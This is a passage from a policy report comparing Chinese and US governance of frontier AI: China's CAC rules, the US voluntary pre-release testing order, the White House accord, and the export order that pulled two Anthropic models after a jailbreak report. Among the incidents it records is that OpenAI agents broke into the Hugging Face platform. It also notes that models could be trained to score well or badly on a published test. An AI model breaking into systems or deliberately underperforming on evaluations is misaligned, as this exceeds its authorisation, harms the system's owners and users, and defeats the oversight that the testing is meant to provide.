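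The methods used to write the rules were more technocratic than the goals. Sheehan found no sign that President Xi Jinping had intervened in the details of the AI regulations, and could often trace provisions to think tanks or academics. The CAC has limited expertise of its own on how to regulate AI, so it may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of the text. An important source of expertise is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that employs engineers as well as policy analysts. Other experts come from universities and companies.

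The CAC listens to different experts depending partly on which bureau is drafting the rules. It has more than a dozen bureaus, and the head of each may prefer lawyers or engineers. The bureau responsible for legal affairs appears to have written the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, while the cybersecurity bureau appears to have drafted those on generative AI. Sheehan inferred this from the addresses given for public comments.

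People without technical expertise had influence too. A 2020 magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders into dangerous driving. It caused a public outcry, and within about a year the CAC had added protections for such workers to its rules on recommendation algorithms. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, popularised the term "deep synthesis" because it sounded more innocent than "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it.

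The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is better described as a political agency that consults outside experts, so its rules are weak evidence for the popular claim that China is an engineering state. The rules don't fit the legal-political category well either, because neither elected politicians nor courts led the process. The CAC could move quickly because the party backed it, its subject was narrow and few other bodies could block the rules. The party chose the goals, and outside experts then helped the CAC write rules that companies could follow.

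### Frontier risk

The content test was not designed for the risks that most concern people who study frontier models. A model that scores 95% on political and social questions may still be able to break into a power station's network. The measures also don't apply to models that developers keep for internal use, however capable they are.

China has started to address these risks in documents with less legal force. In September 2024, TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. It also introduces a way of grading risks. The Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification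 of frontier risks.

A classification lets different institutions discuss risks in the same terms, but TC260 has no power to hold back a release. Its later work has also been general. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the ethics and safety guidelines TC260 issued in May 2026 are a "principle-based and reference technical document".

Political leaders have since taken up the subject. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). On 9 October the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued joint guidance on "new quality productive forces", the party's term for growth led by advanced technology. Xinhua published the full text as *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026).

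The October guidance is mostly industrial policy. One sentence calls for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and another calls for stronger governance of AI and biology. Neither sentence names a responsible agency, a capability threshold or a deadline. The guidance puts the NDRC and the party's economic policy office in charge of coordinating the whole programme, though neither specialises in testing models. Xi had already used the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" in a 2018 speech. The guidance does show that AI emergencies are now on the leadership's agenda, and a more detailed plan may follow.

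A comprehensive AI law could have settled who is responsible. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare one for the legislature. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* predicted a first draft no earlier than late 2024, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gave a similar date. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" plan (translated by Geopolitechs) still called for progress on AI legislation. By June 2026, however, Sheehan was saying that China had adopted narrow regulations instead of a comprehensive law, and the October guidance doesn't mention such a law.

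The narrow approach has continued. On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks that include monitoring job losses and giving early warning of them (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Narrow rules work well when one agency is clearly responsible for each problem, but no agency has that role for frontier risk in China, since it concerns the internet regulator, the police, the intelligence service, the army and several economic ministries.

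China has people who can test for such risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has had an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing since February 2025. But these bodies can't order a company to do anything. According to the Asia Society, they also appear to lack the working relationships with security agencies that would let them test models under classified conditions, as America's CAISI can.

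The quickest remedy might be to add tests for dangerous capabilities to the filing system, because companies already need its clearance before they launch. The CAC would have to hire or borrow specialists in biology and offensive hacking, fields far from its usual work. It would also have to extend the rules to models that companies haven't yet offered to the public, which would reverse one of the main concessions of 2023.

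### Predictability for companies

The CAC moved quickly, but the 2023 measures weren't especially hard to foresee. The draft said they would take effect in 2023, leaving the day and month blank, and they did. Companies had 33 days between the publication of the final measures and their effective date, just over the normal American minimum for agency rules but far short of the six months that international trade guidance recommends for technical regulations.

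The content of the rules was harder to predict. A company that began in April to collect users' real identities and look for a way to guarantee true answers would have prepared for requirements that had been dropped by July. Most of the surprises were welcome, and a company that followed the public debate could have guessed their direction.

The measures have also lasted. Though titled "interim", they were still the basis of the approval system in 2026. Chinese regulators usually add to their rules rather than reverse them, but this meant that a company making face-swapping software came under three successive regulations between late 2019 and August 2023. Sheehan reports that regulators know this confuses companies and accept it as a downside of regulating a technology that changes quickly.

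Approval of an individual model is much less predictable. The published pass mark helps because a company can run the test itself before filing. But officials decide which answers to political questions are correct, and their decisions can change with party policy. The measures also set no deadline for the CAC's review. Even a developer that knows the rules thoroughly could therefore be unable to tell investors whether its product will launch in one month or six.

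Companies can often see the general direction of policy well in advance. The State Council's 2017 AI plan gave a rough timetable for AI regulation up to 2030, and the committees that write standards and voluntary certifications tend to try out ideas before the ideas become binding rules. Large companies with staff on those committees presumably learn more from these trials than small or foreign companies do.

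These signals are less useful for predicting policy on frontier risk. The 2023 announcement of an AI law gave companies reason to expect a draft by about the end of 2024, which would have led them to plan for the wrong thing. Since October 2026 they have known that the leadership wants a system for AI warnings and emergencies, but not whether the CAC, the NDRC or the Ministry of State Security will run it.

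## The United States order on testing models before release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to a small group of organisations. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but its skill with code makes it unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model's early finds included thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. According to Willison (2026), a software developer writing that day, Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to prepare because such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to safety.

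The access programme, Project Glasswing, started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations.

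Anthropic was deciding who got a head start in defending against a new kind of attack. Officials in several countries responded to the announcement. In Washington, it changed the course of an administration that had promised not to interfere with the industry. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its first plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block their release.

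### The testing centre

The government already had a body that tested frontier models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards institute NIST. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact within the government.

CAISI sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them, and it can't stop a release, whatever it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements allow testing in classified environments. The Miami Herald reported that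 CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations.

Its leadership changed repeatedly that spring and summer. Collin Burns lasted four days as director in April, and accounts of his departure differ. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department said it chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, and Quartz (2026) found no official reason for his exit. The director of NIST, who had arrived only in June, became acting head.

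On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish where possible, arguing that its published work helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

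The pause was either partial or short. NIST lists CAISI assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out on 16 June and 14 August. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so a report on them reveals no American company's secrets. The administration may have found those reports easier to allow than reports on unreleased American models.

The Department of Energy runs the separate, top-secret tests for nuclear risks described earlier. Anthropic couldn't do these alone, because judging whether an answer about weapon design is accurate requires classified information. In cybersecurity, the government has less of an advantage over the companies, which employ many of the people who know the field best.

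### The cancelled signing

In May the White House prepared to make pre-release testing more formal through an executive order, which a president can sign without a vote in Congress. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already on their flights.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Kevin Frazier and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reconstruct the episode from press reports and a leaked draft. Under the draft they describe, developers could volunteer to show the government new models in a window of up to 90 days. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the president on the morning of the ceremony, apparently without telling other officials. He raised a concern from parts of the industry that voluntary reviews would turn into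 a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China.

The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* adds Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to the list of callers. President Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The calls may not have changed his mind much. A source quoted in Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation", so Sacks may have given him reasons to do what he already preferred.

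Others wanted the order signed, reportedly including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Days before the ceremony, the political strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing, which went well beyond the draft. Senior aides then persuaded the president that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news account reposted by the University of Georgia. He approved a revised text on the evening of 1 June and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

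The main change from the leaked draft was the window, which fell from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was otherwise nearly identical. A company that had read the leak could therefore foresee almost everything in the order except its date and the length of the window, the number that mattered most for the company's release schedule.

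The length of the review window also affects the reviewers' workload. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and ask whether CAISI has the resources to handle that many. At that pace, if every model used the full window, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. The shorter window leaves less time for each model but requires a much smaller operation.

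### What the order provides

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defences. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue directives on protecting civilian networks. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate searching for software flaws and distributing patches.

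Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of tests that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

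Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger is based on what a model can do, so it could cover a small but dangerous model and exclude a large but harmless one. But a developer has to ask whether its model meets the threshold, because it can't work this out in advance as it can with training compute. The NSA could also move the threshold without telling the public. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published test could reveal what the NSA knows about attacking networks, and companies could train their models to do well or badly on it.

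The order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST has a consulting role through the Commerce Department, but Commerce isn't on the list of officials whom the NSA director must consult about the label. The order gives the NSA authority over the label, which narrows the expertise-authority gap for cyber risks because the agency has deep knowledge of hacking. But the NSA has less experience than CAISI in testing AI models. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't be "covered" just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

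The same section directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will also get the model early.

Press accounts differ on when the government's 30 days of access to a model would fall. Several, including one reposted by the University of Georgia, put them before the model's public release. The order says that the government may have access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the law firm McDermott reads it the same way in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

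Counting the 30 days before release to trusted partners, rather than before public release, can make a large difference. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and uses the full 30 days. Trusted partners, perhaps a bank and a power company, could then have it from 1 October. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public might get the model in November, the following spring, or never. If the 30 days ran before public release, the government and the partners would both have to fit their early access into September. The order's version resembles Project Glasswing, with the government getting access first. It is less clear what happens when a developer wants to skip the partners and release a model straight to the public.

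Participation is voluntary, and nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft contained the same disclaimer, so Sacks was objecting to what the scheme might become. The order also says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a bank that officials leave off the list of trusted partners can't rely on it to sue. The courts are barely a veto point, which helps explain the speed, but affected companies also lose a way to make officials give reasons.

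### A framework that few people have read

The framework was due by 1 August. In late July, companies still didn't know how a review would work, which models would count or whether the process was truly voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finished on time. The administration wouldn't say what the framework contained, though the order had classified only the benchmark. The official told Axios that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

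Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House showed the final version to staff from a larger group of invited companies, who could not photograph or scan it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that these staff have since had to rely partly on memory.

Much of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings who spoke to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework covers closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. One source summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who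 does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the results more relevant to the product customers will receive, but it leaves companies less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that it shouldn't be read as restricting them after release. This is a large gap, because testing before release is most useful when nobody can recall the model afterwards. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

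The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. This gap became apparent in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

The secrecy affected companies unequally. People in the industry told Semafor that firms officials hadn't briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warnings that Washington "may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

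The administration kept its announced date, which is one test of predictability, but withheld most of the information a company would need to plan for the result. If Stiglitz is right that delegation builds trust through open procedure, the technical quality of the reviews probably won't make up for this, and outsiders can't judge that quality anyway.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

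On 29 September the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which later White House statements list as SpaceX). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that a separate order signed that day made it the government's preferred term. NIST now calls its testing centre CAISSI.

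The accord is one page long and followed a run of safety failures at the leading companies. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the president called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. The text also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so both men could find support for their views in it.

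Under the June order, government officials examine a model before others receive it. The accord shifted the emphasis to the companies' own testing, in which a company pays an auditor and reports to its own board. These auditors may have more skill and better access than any agency, but their client is the company they examine. This comes close to the information capture that von Knebel warns about, unless the auditors can publish their findings or report them to an official who can act.

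The accord set no dates. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took on setting them after it adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. On 3 December its members met the six companies, and the White House published the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

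| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

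The controls are partly meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The phrase describes the Hugging Face incident fairly well. The companies had 28 days to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, so a company could meet every deadline with a weak standard and an auditor who had barely started.

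### How fast the government moved

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI announces agreements with three more companies | 5 May | 28 |
| White House cancels the signing | 21 May | 44 |
| President signs the order | 2 June | 56 |
| Framework due | 1 August | 116 |
| President and six companies sign the accord | 29 September | 175 |
| White House publishes the companies' deadlines | 3 December | 240 |

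The United States reached an official text in 56 days. China's internet regulator took 132 days after ChatGPT's release to publish a draft of its generative AI measures. But the Chinese rules became binding on companies after 258 days, while the American order is binding only on federal agencies and will remain voluntary for companies.

It is harder to measure how long the technical assessment took. Anthropic published its own test results with the announcement, so officials had a detailed assessment on the first day, though it came from the company they might want to regulate. If CAISI or the NSA checked those results before the president signed the order, they have not said so publicly. The administration was quick largely because it took the company's warning seriously and chose to issue an order that needed no vote, public consultation or agreed definition of the models it covered.

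### The case for voluntary testing

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft, even with its 90-day window. They accept that companies that take part will release their models later than those that don't, and that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some firms. They think early access is worth these drawbacks because it lets defenders find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tool. The results of Project Glasswing support this part of the argument, though they come from Anthropic and its partners and don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

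They also argue that without an order, the government would still seek access to powerful models and get it through private arrangements that Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, calls "opaque and essentially lawless". After a serious attack, officials would write rules in a panic. Businesses might meanwhile hesitate to use new models at all if they couldn't tell how risky the models were. The lobbying firm BGR, whose clients would be affected by the order, called the signed version "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

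Voluntary testing also lets officials learn from repeated contact with developers, as China's internet regulator did, if the leading companies keep taking part. But a company can leave whenever a review becomes inconvenient, and the companies whose models most need review are the most likely to leave.

### Policy by personal access

Most criticism of the May episode concerned how the president reached his decision. Five companies had planned for the ceremony and several departments had negotiated the text before a few telephone calls stopped it. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that policy under this administration depends on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who used to advise a Senate committee, told Fortune (2026) that the public back-and-forth showed that factions were competing.

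The calls probably changed less than this suggests. The order came back within 12 days with its window cut by two-thirds but nearly everything else unchanged. While it was on hold, Tech Policy Press argued that the government was building the new system anyway, with intelligence agencies leading the evaluations and the civilian centre sidelined. CAISI was reportedly already forming a task force for classified tests. The evidence for the callers' influence also comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom had lost the argument that day and had reason to blame someone.

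Three companies commented on the draft framework, a larger group saw the final version at a closed meeting, and everyone else relied on leaks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors, and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. The order's disclaimer rules out a formal licence, but companies may still feel that they had better volunteer, particularly after a June export order restricted two of Anthropic's models. By mid-June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

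A president can revoke an executive order as quickly as he can sign one, and companies can abandon the accord without breaking any law. Frazier and Rozenshtein therefore think stability will have to come from Congress, where bills on frontier AI have not yet become law.

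## The United States export order on two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order on voluntary testing, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the government used export-control law to force both off the market, the first time it had restricted access to a particular AI model.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the public version. Its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Anthropic had warned at the launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past such safeguards.

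### From launch to shutdown

On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safety controls, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). But the finding that reached the White House came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws in a way they thought its safeguards should have stopped.

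*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

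At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for every customer.

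Jassy's call probably wasn't the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use the earlier Mythos model, and officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks*.

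### How an export rule became a recall

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, available on the government's GovInfo site, exempts most export-control work from that requirement and from the usual provisions on judicial review. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can therefore send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

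Export law can also apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who work at Anthropic.

A rule like this is hard to apply to a cloud service. Suppose a New York bank has built Fable 5 into its programming software, and three engineers use it: an American, an Indian with permanent residence, and an Indian on a temporary work visa. The order bars only the third. Anthropic can't tell them apart by location or login, because all three work in the same building and their requests come through the bank's single account. The bank would have to check everyone's immigration status and block some of its staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos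 5* points out that automated agents and customer-facing systems can also call a model, sometimes on behalf of a person whose nationality nobody has recorded.

Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order would in effect take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, officials used the nationality rule to recall a product they had no ordinary power to recall.

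Lawyers disagree about whether the government had the authority to issue the order. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because export rules cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user who queries a model never receives its weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

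A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court had much less reason to answer the question. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision may offer little help in a case like this because it rests on judicial review provisions that the export statute excludes. The expectation that agencies would now avoid stretching older statutes may therefore not hold for export controls.

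### Two accounts of the same day

Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness". David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that it then acted "reluctantly". Another official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

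Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor and already known. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It also claimed that the government had explicitly approved the launch, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that officials knew of the launch and didn't object. No public document shows which account is true.

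The accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Officials wanted the models taken down, and Anthropic declined because it thought the jailbreak was minor. The dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, which testers could have determined.

### Who had tested what

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The US government hasn't published its results. Amazon's report came after the launch. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, to review it, and she thought the government's response was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

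At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer doesn't establish that CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out. If it had, the government has not published the result. Officials had about a day between Jassy's warning and the letter, which was perhaps enough time to repeat the jailbreak but probably not to compare Fable 5 properly with its rivals.

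Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. If so, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos, but no published rule contained such a threshold. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the models and whether other models had the same capability. They asked for answers by 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

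Before the order was lifted, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the NSA tested its first changes and judged them inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to an older model instead.

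Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This seems to conflict with the government's earlier judgment that the old safeguards were too weak to leave in place for a weekend. Perhaps the researchers thought the old safeguards were strong overall but wanted one gap closed. CAISI hasn't published its findings, so outsiders have only summaries from Anthropic and an unnamed official.

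Officials at first reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build, but they later accepted much less.

### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the order's nationality restrictions. The public model stayed offline until 1 July, the day after he withdrew the whole order.

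In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic gave more detail in its own announcement, promising the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help the evaluators, and computing power for tests.

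Much of this resembles the testing that the president's order of 2 June had made voluntary. S&P Global reported that Kessler made clear at the July hearing that BIS can restrict a model if its developer doesn't go through that process. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have to consider that.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. The government might have disagreed, but with an agreed scale the two sides could at least have argued about a specific score. Such a scale would also supply part of what Bailey's ladder of responses needs.

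### Speed and predictability

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to technical assessment | No published government assessment before the order |
| Time to official text | 3 days after launch, 1 day after Jassy's warning |
| Time to binding effect | The same day |
| Announced dates | None; the order applied "until further notice" |
| Final text against draft | No public draft |
| Reversal | Partial after 14 days, complete after 18 |
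| Notice | None, apart from the 90-minute ultimatum |

The export order closely resembles the hypothetical Country A's sudden ban on port software. It bound Anthropic within hours, whereas the testing order of 2 June still binds no company.

Customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch models without warning, although Anthropic's older models stayed available. Security teams lost a tool they were using to find flaws, and more than 100 specialists signed an open letter saying the order could do more harm than good. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks, quoted in *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*, called improvised rules "the hardest thing to plan around".

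Foreign governments had no say in the order and no date for its end. European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's control a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The order also undercut the administration's programme to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to this White House, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that officials no longer seemed to consider the programme's strategy relevant. Even after 30 June, only vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.

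It can be reasonable to act before the tests are finished. A company can switch a cloud model off and on again, so a mistaken suspension does limited damage, while a serious jailbreak could do a lot of harm in a few weeks. These are reasons for a short suspension with a stated reason and conditions for ending it. Adding an expiry date and a test for Anthropic to pass would have delayed Lutnick's letter by a few hours at most. Officials could therefore have avoided most of the unpredictability by using the power differently, and still acted quickly.

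The case also reverses the usual order, in which expert advice comes before a decision. BIS had the authority and acted first, and the clearest evidence of CAISI's involvement comes from the negotiations afterwards. By then OpenAI had limited a release at the government's request, making GPT-5.6 available on 26 June only to a short list of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

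## California's frontier AI law and the dispute with Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so state law reaches most of the leading American developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the legislature's first bill on frontier models in September 2024, asked outside experts for advice, and signed a much weaker bill exactly a year later.

### The vetoed bill

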